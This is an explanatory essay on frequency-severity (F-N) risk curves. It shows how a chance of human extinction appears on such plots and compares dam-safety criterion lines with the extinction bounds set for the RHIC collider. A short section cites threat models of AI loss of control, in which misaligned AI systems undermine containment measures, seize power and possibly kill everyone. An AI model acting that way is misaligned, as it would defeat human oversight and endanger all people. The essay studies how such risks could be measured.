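# Extinction and loss of control on frequency-severity plots: showing the chance that everyone dies

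## How a frequency-severity curve works and what a point mass does to it

A frequency-severity plot shows how often an activity kills people and how many it kills at a time. Engineers and safety regulators use such plots for dams, chemical works, railways and flood defences. The usual form is the F-N curve, where N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of events that kill at least that many. The format has begun to appear in work on artificial intelligence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) names it as one way to draw a limit on the risk from the most capable AI systems. But some people who think about AI systems escaping human control expect such a disaster to kill either few people or everyone, with little in between. If they are right, what should the right-hand end of the curve look like?

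A point mass at extinction gives the frequency-severity curve a long flat stretch that ends in a sharp drop. The flat stretch is easy to misread, for reasons that take some arithmetic to explain.

### Reading an F-N curve

The height of the curve at N = 100 is the combined frequency of all accidents that kill at least 100 people, including those that kill 5,000. The curve doesn't directly show the frequency of accidents that kill exactly 100, but that frequency is the size of the drop just after 100. Statisticians call this kind of curve an exceedance curve. For each size of loss, it gives the probability or frequency of a loss at least that large. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, mentions euros and square kilometres of damaged wetland as other measures of loss besides deaths.

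London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* points out that the curve can only fall or stay level from left to right, because any accident that kills 1,000 people has also killed 100 or more. The curve falls at death tolls that occur and stays level across those that don't.

Both axes are nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the quantity by ten. On an ordinary axis long enough to show a disaster with 10,000 deaths, everything below 100 deaths would sit in the first hundredth of the width. Frequencies vary even more. A sample chart in Lewis's *Risk Criteria* (2007), a paper on the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, has a vertical axis that runs from one event in ten years down to one in a billion years. Logarithmic axes make these charts harder to read, and Lewis lists the cumulative form among the charts' drawbacks because people who are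 not risk specialists find it hard to interpret.

One common use of these curves is to compare risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* to compare fatal railway accidents between 1967 and 2001 with those on the roads and in the air. The most famous chart of this kind, which TU Delft reproduces, comes from a petrochemical storage project on soft ground in Tokyo Bay. The client had to convince a regulator that the risk of a spill was small enough, and the project team did this by plotting the site's estimated risk next to that of other engineering works around the world.

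Regulators can also draw a limit directly on the plot. This is the criterion line, and Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give its usual formula:

$$C(N) = \frac{L}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Here C(N) is the highest tolerable frequency of events that kill N or more people, L is the value of C(N) at N = 1, and α is the slope, which sets how fast C(N) falls as N rises. The formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. An activity passes if no part of its curve rises above the line.

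With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Frequency times deaths is then the same everywhere on the line, so each expected death counts equally whether people die one at a time or thousands at once. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the same textbook, calls this risk neutral. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of 2 and starts from L = 1 in 1,000, which gives 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for a hundred or more.

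A slope of 2 gives each death much more weight in a large accident than in a small one. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj expresses the difference in money. If preventing one death in a single-fatality accident is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 1 puts the same value on preventing each death in a larger accident. A slope of 2 raises that value to 7 billion francs per death in an accident that kills 1,000. Høj thinks such weights are hard to defend, and would rather see analysts model the indirect consequences of large accidents.

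### Three events, worked by hand

Take an imaginary activity that can go wrong in three ways. One kind of accident kills 10 people and has a frequency of 1 in 100 a year. Another kills 1,000, at 1 in 10,000 a year. The last kills all 8 billion people alive, at 1 in a million a year. World population, the largest possible number of immediate deaths, goes by the letter H. (An event that kills everyone can happen only once, so its "frequency" is really a probability for each year. With numbers this small the two are nearly the same.)

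To get F(N), add up the frequencies of all the events that kill N or more.

| Deaths, N | Events that count | F(N) per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | all three | 0.010101 |
| 11 to 1,000 | the 1,000-death and 8-billion-death events | 0.000101 |
| 1,001 to 8 billion | the 8-billion-death event | 0.000001 |
| more than 8 billion | none | 0 |

The plotted curve looks like a staircase. The top step spans one factor of ten on the horizontal axis, and the next spans two. The third step, the shelf, is level at one in a million for almost seven factors of ten, about 70% of the plot's width, and the curve then drops to zero at H.

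The exceedance curve is level along the shelf because nothing in the example kills between 1,001 and 7,999,999,999 people. The whole height of the shelf comes from the one event at its far end. Someone who looks up N = 1 million and finds a frequency of one in a million a year may well conclude, wrongly, that the activity carries that chance of a disaster with about a million deaths.

Expected deaths per year are the sum over all outcomes of annual probability times number killed. The 10-death accident contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the 1,000-death accident contributes 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. The last event contributes 8 billion × 0.000001 = 8,000. The total is 8,000.2 deaths a year, and all but 0.2 of them come from the rarest event.

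Expected deaths also equal the area under the curve, but only on linear axes. London Reconnections warns that logarithmic scales make this area difficult to judge by eye. Here, the shelf at the bottom of the chart holds more than 99.99% of the area, because it would be eight billion units long on a linear axis, yet the tall stairs on the left look like most of the risk.

A criterion line with slope 1 and L = 0.1 has a value of 1 in 100 a year at 10 deaths and 1 in 10,000 a year at 1,000 deaths. Each of the two smaller accidents, taken alone, would lie exactly on this line. Because the curve also counts larger events, it exceeds the line by 1% at both points. If the line were extended to 8 billion deaths, its value there would be about 1 in 80 billion a year, and the curve would be 80,000 times as high as the line.

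However, a pass or a fail is a blunt verdict because it depends only on the worst point of the curve. Evans and Høj restate this objection, which Evans and N. Verlander made in 1997, preferring to compare expected deaths. Høj shows how much expected deaths can differ between curves that get the same verdict. Any single event on a slope-1 line with L = 0.01 carries 0.01 expected deaths a year, wherever on the line it sits. A curve that touches the same line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000 also just passes, but it carries 0.075, or 7.5 times as many, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000 is about 7.5. Extending the sum to 8 billion deaths would raise it to only about 23. So a curve that slopes down smoothly along the line and a curve with one lump on the line differ in expected deaths by much less than the factor of 80,000 above, which came from how far the lump stood above the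 line.

### What a lump at H does to the rest of the curve

A point mass is a nonzero probability assigned to one exact outcome. All three events in the example are point masses, but for the smaller two this is a simplification. A real accident of the kind that kills about 1,000 people might kill 870 or 1,150, and with enough detail the step in the curve would become a slope. An exact value is easier to justify at H, because no disaster can kill more people than there are.

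In an exceedance curve a point mass makes a step, a vertical drop whose height is the probability of that outcome. Write p for the probability that everyone dies in a given year, and F₀(N) for the curve without that outcome. Then

$$F(N) = F_0(N) + p \quad \text{for } N \le H, \qquad F(N) = 0 \quad \text{for } N > H$$

An event that kills everyone also kills 10 or more people, and 1,000 or more, so p raises the curve by the same amount at every point to the left of H.

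Hardly any of this lift is visible. Distances on a logarithmic axis represent ratios, so the visible rise at any point depends on the size of p relative to the curve's earlier height there. In the worked example, the lump raises the left-most stair from 0.0101 to 0.010101. On a chart with 5 centimetres per factor of ten, that moves the stair up by two thousandths of a millimetre. The middle stair moves up by a fifth of a millimetre, roughly the thickness of the printed line. Past 1,000 deaths, where there was no curve before, the lump adds a shelf.

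The same holds where smaller disasters become rarer gradually as size increases. If F₀(N) is 0.1/N, which has slope 1, and p is still one in a million, the two are equal at N = 100,000. Well below that size, F₀ is much larger than p, so the lump makes no visible difference to the curve. The curve begins to bend around 100,000, and farther right, where F₀ has fallen well below p, it runs nearly level until H. If p is 1 in 10,000 instead, the bend moves back to N = 1,000.

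The curve drops to zero at H, but a logarithmic axis has no zero, so the vertical line there runs off the bottom of the chart. The line's printed length depends on where the axis ends. The probability of extinction is the height of the flat part of the curve just before the drop.

The drop may also lie beyond the right-hand edge of the chart. The horizontal axis of the sample chart in Lewis stops at 10,000 deaths, which is enough for a refinery. On such a chart, the example curve would end in a short level stretch at one in a million that runs into the right-hand edge. The curve would look the same if the third event killed 20,000 people instead of 8 billion, although the expected deaths from that event would be 0.02 a year instead of 8,000.

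Extending the axis to H fixes this, but it crowds the most severe outcomes together at the end of the plot. On a chart 20 centimetres wide that covers ten factors of ten, the point where half of humanity dies is 6 millimetres to the left of the point where everyone dies. A disaster that left 1% of people alive, some 80 million survivors, would be less than a tenth of a millimetre from extinction. Readers won't be able to see that difference, so anyone who thinks it matters will have to label it in words.

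The formula in TU Delft, read strictly, gives the probability of more than N deaths, while most F-N charts use N or more. The difference is negligible for a dam. At H, however, the last point of the curve is one in a million under "N or more" and zero under "more than N", because nothing can kill more than everyone. A plot meant to show extinction therefore needs the "N or more" definition.

### Why AI might put a lump there

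Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control in a way people cannot readily reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that control be extremely costly or impossible to regain, a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people gradually hand over control and cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. Neither has to end in mass death. Definitions vary a good deal, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort the scenarios by degree, from deviations that are easy to contain up to human extinction.

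AI takeover is the extreme form of loss of control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines it as misaligned AIs, systems whose behaviour goes egregiously against their developers' intentions, seizing effectively all power. In a LessWrong post, John Clark Levin expects a "sharply bimodal" result. Either people stop a hostile system before it has done much harm, or their defences collapse and little then prevents it from killing everyone. Few outcomes would fall in the gap between these two, so the curve would be close to the shelf and the cliff. Redwood Research puts real weight on outcomes in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survive. On that view, the shelf would slope downward as it approached H, and the drop at H would be smaller.

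## Dam safety charts: where regulators end the criterion line

A large dam above a city is one of the few structures whose failure could kill thousands of people. Dam engineers routinely compare estimated risks with criterion lines, and they have had to decide how to continue the line once deaths run into the thousands. The main guidelines nearly agree on the left of the chart, where deaths are fewer. On the right, some lines go flat and others give way to case-by-case review, while Hong Kong's line for hazardous plants drops vertically. Anyone who extends a line to 8 billion deaths has to pick one of these endings, and the chance of extinction the line would allow depends almost entirely on that choice.

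### Four guidelines for dams

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates hydropower dams in the United States that the federal government doesn't own. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) set the limit for one or more deaths at 1 in 1,000 a year and lower it with a slope of 1. The limit is therefore 1 in 10,000 for ten deaths and 1 in a million for a thousand. Frequency times deaths is 0.001 everywhere on this line, and FERC states the limit in that form, as 0.001 lives a year. Only deaths beyond those that the same flood would have caused without a dam failure count. (FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021) still call the 2016 document interim.)

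A dam above the line is unacceptable "except in extraordinary circumstances". The owner of a dam below the line must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further work is impracticable or costs far too much for what it achieves.

FERC's chart has a box in its lower right corner for failures that would kill at least 1,000 people and have a probability below 1 in a million a year. For these failures, FERC reviews the project's benefits and risks as a whole. Its staff scrutinize how much confidence the risk estimate deserves and expect the project to comply fully with the engineering guidelines. Without the box, the criterion line would continue down to 1 in 10 million a year at 10,000 deaths, where the chart ends.

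The US Army Corps of Engineers has a similar line and a similar box. Its dam safety regulation, USACE (2014), requires an official review if a failure could kill 1,000 or more people or if the probability of such a toll is below 1 in a million. Read literally, this requires a review of every dam whose failure could kill 1,000 people, however likely that failure is. The regulation joins the same two conditions with "and" for average deaths per year, so the "or" may be a drafting slip.

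The Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states. In its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the criterion line is level at 1 in 10,000 a year up to 10 deaths, falls to 1 in a million a year at 1,000 deaths (a slope of −1 on log scales), and is level again after that. Reclamation's previous chart had a box like FERC's, but the bureau removed the box's left edge in 2022 because it now applies ALARP everywhere on the chart.

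Australia's line goes flat at a much lower death toll. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) levelled its line at 1 in a million a year in 1994 and raised that floor to 1 in 100,000 in 2003, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019). On a slope-1 line that starts at 1 in 1,000, the 2003 floor begins at 100 deaths. For new dams, ANCOLD made both the line and the floor ten times stricter. ANCOLD has since replaced the 2003 edition.

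### Dots and curves

FERC and the Corps plot their estimates as F-N curves, but Reclamation plots a dot for each way the dam could fail, at that failure's yearly probability and average death toll. In an example from the Bureau of Reclamation's 2019 chapter, one kind of failure at an imaginary dam kills either 34 or 225 people, but its dot is at the average, 43.

A chart of dots shows a lump of probability at extinction fairly well. The third event in the earlier worked example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance that all 8 billion people die, would be a single dot at the far right, with no shelf to misread. But the Bureau of Reclamation also plots one dot for the total risk of each dam. If an analyst merged all three events of the worked example into one dot, it would sit at about 1 in 100 a year and 792,000 deaths, although none of the events kills 792,000 people. The Bureau's 2022 guidelines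 give no weight to the average toll because a dam cannot fail in an average manner.

### Why the lines go flat

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) cites the wish to improve on the bureau's failure record as one reason for the limit of 1 in 10,000. When the bureau's Teton Dam failed in 1976, that record stood at one failure in about 10,300 dam-years of operation. The 2022 guidelines also compare the limit with the average US resident's chance of dying from any cause in 2019, which was about 0.9%, or roughly 90 times the limit.

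The slope has less support. In the 2011 rationale, Reclamation argues that a plane crash with 100 deaths is national news, while 100 separate road deaths pass almost unnoticed, so the tolerable frequency should fall as the death toll rises. This supports a slope above 1, since a slope of 1 gives large accidents no extra weight. By 2022 the bureau considered the exact slope less important than the general principle that dams able to cause mass casualties must meet a higher standard. That seems reasonable for a dam that might kill 300 people.

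The regulators give several reasons for the flat part, and the most common is that engineers can't estimate such small probabilities. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2003 line had no floor, so its engineers had to extrapolate floods and earthquakes far beyond their reliable data. Reclamation's 2011 rationale describes the uncertainty as extreme for events rarer than about 1 in a million a year. For levees, USACE (2019) gives the same reason for closely scrutinizing cases with 1,000 or more deaths and a breach probability of 1 in a million or less. The dam safety committee of New South Wales, whose treatment of large death tolls both US agencies copied, had little confidence in any estimate below 1 in 100,000.

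ANCOLD called its floor "without precedent" and defended it as the lowest risk that engineers could realistically assure. Its reason was partly that many existing dams were built when technology was very poor, and nobody can bring them fully up to modern standards. ANCOLD saw the choice as accepting the floor or abandoning these dams.

Reclamation argued in 2022 that without the floor, dams with a failure probability below 1 in a million would compete for funds with dams that are far more likely to fail and easier to fix.

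In 2011 the bureau declined to set a probability below which nobody need consider reducing the risk. It also declined to set a death toll above which no probability was low enough, because such a rule could force it to close very valuable dams. The flat line of 2022 is less absolute than the probability floor the bureau rejected in 2011, because ALARP still applies below the line and the bureau expects more effort to reduce the risk as the possible death toll rises.

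None of these arguments implies that deaths beyond the first thousand matter less. When the risk is to everyone alive, estimation is even harder, but the argument about money reverses. A dam at Reclamation's limit for 10 deaths carries 0.001 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone carries 8,000. FERC cites a US Department of Transportation figure of $9.2 million for the value of preventing one death. At that value, removing the extinction risk would be worth about $74 billion a year.

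### Hong Kong's wall at 1,000 deaths

Hong Kong's regulators set a cut-off, which Reclamation declined to do. On their chart for hazardous installations, a vertical line at 1,000 deaths runs down to 1 in a billion a year. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Hazard to Human Life Assessment* gives the cut-off's purpose as avoiding disasters with more than 1,000 deaths. At that toll, Hong Kong's limit is a thousand times stricter than the American dam line.

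What each rule covers may be part of the explanation. In a paper for the Hazards 30 conference on process safety, Lee traces the cut-off to interim guidelines of 1990, which applied only to new installations, extensions of existing ones, and new development nearby. Refusing permission for an unbuilt plant is much less disruptive than draining a reservoir that supplies a city. The Hong Kong Planning Department's *Miscellaneous Planning Standards and Guidelines* (2025) still include a societal risk chart.

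### From 1,000 deaths to 8 billion

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Anyone who extends this well-known anchor point into a line has to choose the slope.

With a slope of 1, L is 50/5,000, or 0.01. The limit at 8 billion deaths is 0.01 divided by 8 billion, which is 1.25 in a trillion a year, or once in 800 billion years. With a slope of 2, L is 50²/5,000, or 0.5, and the limit falls to about 8 in 10²¹ a year.

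These two lines differ by a factor of 2 at 100 deaths and by a factor of 20 at 1,000 deaths. Differences of this size may have little effect on what engineers build. At 8 billion deaths, the lines differ by a factor of 160 million.

The table also extends the other shapes. For the flat lines and for Hong Kong, it keeps the lowest limit unchanged out to H. The last column gives the expected deaths per year from an activity that is exactly at the limit and has no other bad outcome.

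| Shape of line | Limit at 1,000 deaths, per year | Limit at 8 billion deaths, per year | Expected deaths per year at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE anchor, slope 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.25 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| HSE anchor, slope 2 | 1 in 2 million | 8 in 10²¹ | 6 in 100 billion |
| US dam line, slope 1 throughout | 1 in a million | 1.25 in 10 trillion | 0.001 |
| US dam line, flat from 1,000 deaths | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
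| Australian line of 2003, flat from 100 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Hong Kong cut-off | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Hong Kong's rule is the strictest in the table at 1,000 deaths, but at 8 billion deaths (H) it is 800 times looser than the HSE anchor with a slope of 1. The two versions of the US dam line are identical up to 1,000 deaths but differ by a factor of 8 million at H. The highest limit in the table at H is more than 10^15 times the lowest.

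Whether a given chance of extinction is "above the line" depends mostly on the shape chosen for the line. Engineers and officials chose that shape with ordinary accidents in mind, and some of them thought the details unimportant. Forecasts of extinction from AI, usually given as percentages or fractions of a percent over several decades, are far above all the sloping lines, but that is little evidence about whether the lines should apply to extinction.

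### Evans and Verlander's test

Evans and Verlander's 1997 criticism makes it possible to see exactly what each shape demands. Evans and Høj set out the mathematics. Slide the criterion line up or down, without changing its slope, until the activity's curve just touches it from below. The factor by which the line has moved is v, the measure of how intolerable the activity is:

$$v = \max_n \frac{F(n)}{C(n)} = \max_n \frac{F(n)\,n^{\alpha}}{L}$$

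An activity with v = 1 is just tolerable. With v = 2, its curve reaches twice the height of the line at the worst point.

Evans and Verlander object that the verdict rests on the worst point alone. Their more serious objection, in their view, is that the test is incoherent, meaning that it can give conflicting verdicts on the same risks depending on how they are grouped. If two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should also be just tolerable, provided that its allowance is the sum of the two.

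The counterexample uses the line C(n) = 1/n. System 1 has an accident with 10 deaths at a frequency of 0.1 a year, so v is 0.1 × 10 = 1. System 2 has an accident with 100 deaths at 0.01 a year, so v is again 1. Together they have an allowance of 2/n. The combined frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 a year, which gives 0.11 × 10/2 = 0.55. For 100 or more deaths it is 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 100/2 = 0.5. The combined v is the larger value, 0.55. The two systems together therefore appear to use only 55% of their allowance, although each uses all of its own.

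Two systems that fail separately can even pass when grouped. If both accident frequencies were 50% higher, each system alone would have v = 1.5, which is intolerable, but the pair would have v = 0.825 and pass.

Evans and Verlander would replace the test with a rule from decision theory, which is to minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An analyst assigns a harm to each death toll, multiplies it by the frequency of that toll and adds up the results. If harm is the number of deaths, the total is expected deaths. Someone who thinks large disasters are disproportionately bad can give them more weight. Grouping the systems differently does not change the total.

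### The test applied to a lone step

Now take an activity whose only bad outcome is that everyone dies, with probability p a year. F(n) equals p all the way to H, while n^α keeps rising, so the worst point is at H:

$$v = \frac{pH^{\alpha}}{L}$$

With a slope of 1, v is pH/L. Since pH is the expected number of deaths per year, the line is a limit on expected deaths, which is 0.01 a year for the HSE anchor. With a slope of 2, the test limits pH², as if each of the 8 billion deaths counted 8 billion times. On a flat line at height c, v is p/c, which doesn't depend on H, so the limit is the same whether the event kills 10,000 people or everyone.

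Both objections are weak when the curve has only one step. p and H describe the whole curve, so the test ignores none of it. Pooling two activities also causes no trouble if both have only this one outcome and are judged against the same line, because v for the pair is then the average of the two separate values. For someone who measures harm as deaths to the power α, pH^α is the expected disutility, so here the criterion line agrees with Evans and Verlander's own rule.

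Both objections apply again when the step is combined with smaller accidents. With the HSE line at a slope of 1, pooling a just-tolerable extinction risk of 1.25 in a trillion a year with a just-tolerable accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years gives v = 0.5. This is slightly worse than the original counterexample and is the lowest value that two just-tolerable systems with equal allowances can reach. The owner could then double the extinction risk and still pass, even though expected deaths would be 0.03 a year against a joint allowance of 0.02.

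The objection about the worst point also applies here. Suppose a single activity exceeds the same line by 10% at 10 deaths and lies 10% below it at H, so its v is 1.1. Removing the extinction risk would cut expected deaths by 45%, from 0.020 to 0.011 a year, but v would still be 1.1, so a regulator who looked only at v would see no reason to remove that risk.

Expected disutility avoids both problems, but someone has to decide how bad it would be for everyone to die. That judgement is hard, though the slope of a criterion line also implies one. An explicit figure at least lets people argue about extinction without changing the rules for dams. Another option is to derive a separate limit for extinction, as the physicist Adrian Kent did for particle colliders.

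### Charts that inform decisions

Dam regulators answer much of this criticism by not basing decisions on the chart alone. FERC tells its staff and dam owners not to declare a dam safe or unsafe from a risk estimate alone, and describes such estimates as "little more than index values". It wants decisions to be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". The owner must present a safety case, a written argument that connects the estimate to the dam's design, condition and performance. At Reclamation, a good enough case can justify temporarily leaving a dam above the line, or spending money on one below it.

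FERC and the Corps also check expected deaths against a limit of 0.001 a year. This catches some dams that the F-N line would miss because, as Høj's arithmetic showed, a curve that runs along the line can have several times the expected deaths of a single event on it. But both agencies make the same exception here for 1,000 or more deaths at less than 1 in a million a year, so they replace the check with a review in the range where a step at H would account for most of the expected deaths.

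How well the defence works depends on how people use the chart. The Bureau of Reclamation avoided the word "criteria" from the start, and the original developers warned against treating the line as rigid. According to the bureau's 2011 rationale, staff came to treat it that way anyway as new people took over. They recommended action if the average estimate fell above the line and none if it fell below, and they set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. The bureau responded by requiring a written case for every dam safety decision and adding a priority rating based on more than the numbers.

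A written case about a dam can draw on inspections, instrument readings and a record of past failures. FERC's procedure would also call for reviewers to examine the benefits and risks of an activity with a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of killing everyone, and to look closely at how much to trust that estimate. But they would have no past cases of human extinction to check it against.

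## Particle colliders: a risk whose only bad outcome is everyone's death

Particle physicists have also had to judge a risk of extinction without any past cases. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, and newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied with upper limits on the probability. Whether those limits were low enough depends on where a criterion line should end.

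### The killer strangelet

The nuclei of ordinary atoms are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which began as a report for Brookhaven's director, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and their stable form would have to carry a negative charge. They consider each condition unlikely.

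The charge matters because a positive strangelet would gather electrons and stay harmlessly in the wall of the machine, like any other nucleus. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. According to Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth when it reached about a third of a nanogram, and it might keep growing there until all that was left of the planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

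The reaction either stops while the strangelet is microscopic or consumes the planet. Neither paper describes a reaction that kills a few thousand people and then stops. The F-N curve is therefore flat at p from one death to H deaths, and only the value of p is open to dispute.

### Bounds from the Moon and from supernovae

Cosmic rays contain iron and heavier nuclei, and they have been hitting the iron-rich surface of the Moon for about 5 billion years. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that this has caused roughly 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at energies typical of an older and weaker Brookhaven accelerator. They divide this number by a million, to the equivalent of 10²² collisions, because many strangelets made this way would break up before coming to rest. Since the Moon has survived, they put the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision below 1 in 10²². RHIC would produce 2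 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance for the whole experiment would be below 2 in 10¹¹.

This figure assumes that iron at lower energy is a fair substitute for gold at RHIC's energy. Under stricter assumptions, fewer cosmic rays qualify and the bound gets weaker. If only gold striking iron at RHIC's energy counts, the Moon provides no bound.

Dar and colleagues noticed another gap. A strangelet made on the Moon would fly off at almost the speed of light and probably shatter, while a collider, whose beams meet head-on, could make one nearly at rest. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which could also make slow strangelets. These would drift until a forming star swept them up, and would later destroy the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar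 and colleagues assumed that strangelets could raise this rate by at most half without anyone noticing, and derived an upper limit on the risk of 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. If strangelets consume stars very slowly, the limit is a hundred times higher.

The last column of the table shows each bound multiplied by 6 billion, the population figure in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003).

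| Evidence | Collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 10¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | heavy nuclei meeting in space, RHIC energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon | gold on iron, lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon | iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
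| Moon | gold on iron, RHIC energy | none | no limit |

These figures are upper bounds. If the probability were much higher, we would expect to see damage that we don't see. That reasoning is compatible with any lower value, including zero, which Kent says is the right answer if current theory is correct. Anyone who draws the step at 2 in 100 million should label it as the highest step the supernova evidence allows, because readers will otherwise mistake its height for an estimate of the chance of disaster.

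The bounds are also weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the Moon figures correspond to an expected number of exactly one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving that risk, so its survival is little evidence against it. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of three, which makes each Moon bound three times weaker.

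The bound of 2 in a million also depends on physical assumptions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, imagines strangelets that last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They would decay in space long before reaching a star, but in a laboratory they would last long enough to start absorbing the matter around them. Relying on the bound requires confidence that each assumption behind it has no more than about a 2 in a million chance of being wrong. Jaffe and colleagues accept that no purely empirical limit is fully satisfactory, and rest their case mainly on theoretical reasons why dangerous strangelets shouldn't exist or be produced.

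Some physicists were much less careful about what the bounds implied. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their own limit, a run that long would make one dangerous strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

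### From 120 deaths to 1 in 10²²

In a 2003 paper, Kent asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead, a question he thought nobody had seriously examined.

Kent first calculates that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. He doubts that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would set the limit below 10. Standard risk analysis treats a gamble on lives as at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number, so the supernova bound alone isn't enough to establish that the experiment is acceptable. To bring expected deaths below one, the bound would have to be under 1 in 6 billion.

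He then compares the bounds with an existing safety rule. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year. Kent takes a typical accident of this kind to kill about 5 people. If killing 6 billion is at least proportionally worse, the limit is

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-6}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-16} \text{ per year,}$$

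which he rounds to 1 in 10¹⁵. This is a criterion line with a slope of 1, drawn through 5 deaths at 1 in a million and extended to H. Its L is 0.000005, against 0.01 for the extended HSE line, so it is 2,000 times stricter at every death toll. Kent's premise also permits any steeper slope. With a slope of 2 the same starting point leads to about 7 in 10²⁵, which is why he says the acceptable risk should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵ and not merely equal to it.

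I find the arithmetic easier to accept than the starting point.

The board's outer limit for a waste site was 1 in 100,000 a year, and starting from that figure gives a limit ten times looser. More seriously, the board's figures apply to the individuals most at risk, typically between a few and a few hundred people. A limit on each person's risk doesn't tighten as more people are exposed. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies gives each person a one-in-a-million risk, which would just pass. Kent gets his extra factor of a billion by reading the figure as a limit on events that kill about five people. That reading is defensible, since the board was thinking of people near a waste site, not the whole species, but the rule doesn't require it.

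Finally, Kent counts future lives. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each living 100 years, for the billion years the Earth has left, there will be 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number alive today. Dividing the limit by ten million gives 1 in 10²² a year. On the plot, this moves the step from H to 10¹⁷, where the limit is read from the same line. Kent calls counting future lives controversial, and concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss when people never exist.

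The collider bounds are far above these limits. Spread over ten years, the supernova bound is 2 in a billion a year, which is 2 million times Kent's limit of 1 in 10¹⁵. Even the strongest Moon bound is 2,000 times his limit.

### Objections, and the asteroid test

Alvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova paper and led CERN's panel on the subject, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent presents the 120 deaths as a worst case, though, and De Rújula would have a point if they were meant as a forecast. Kent asks whether we would go ahead if we knew the probability was as high as the bound. If we wouldn't, the bound alone isn't enough reassurance.

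Other critics said that Kent had ignored the experiment's benefits. Kent calls this partly fair, because a discovery at RHIC might save a great many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a chance of disaster near 1 in 10¹⁵. He replies that this would make the risk worth taking, whereas the laboratories had told the public that it was negligible. He also thinks the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, because people would refuse to accept those deaths even knowing what the experiment was for.

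Kent answers the objection that limits this strict would stop most human activity by saying that nobody had tried very hard to meet them. He argues that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the RHIC risk a good deal. He accepts that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen.

Another way to set the limit is the "asteroid test", which compares an artificial risk with the natural risk of extinction from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe us out, so the natural risk is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. The test accepts an artificial risk below about 1 in a billion a year or, in a stricter version, far below that. Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the idea as a possible justification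 for the bounds. The supernova bound is twice the looser limit, and the strongest Moon bound is well below it.

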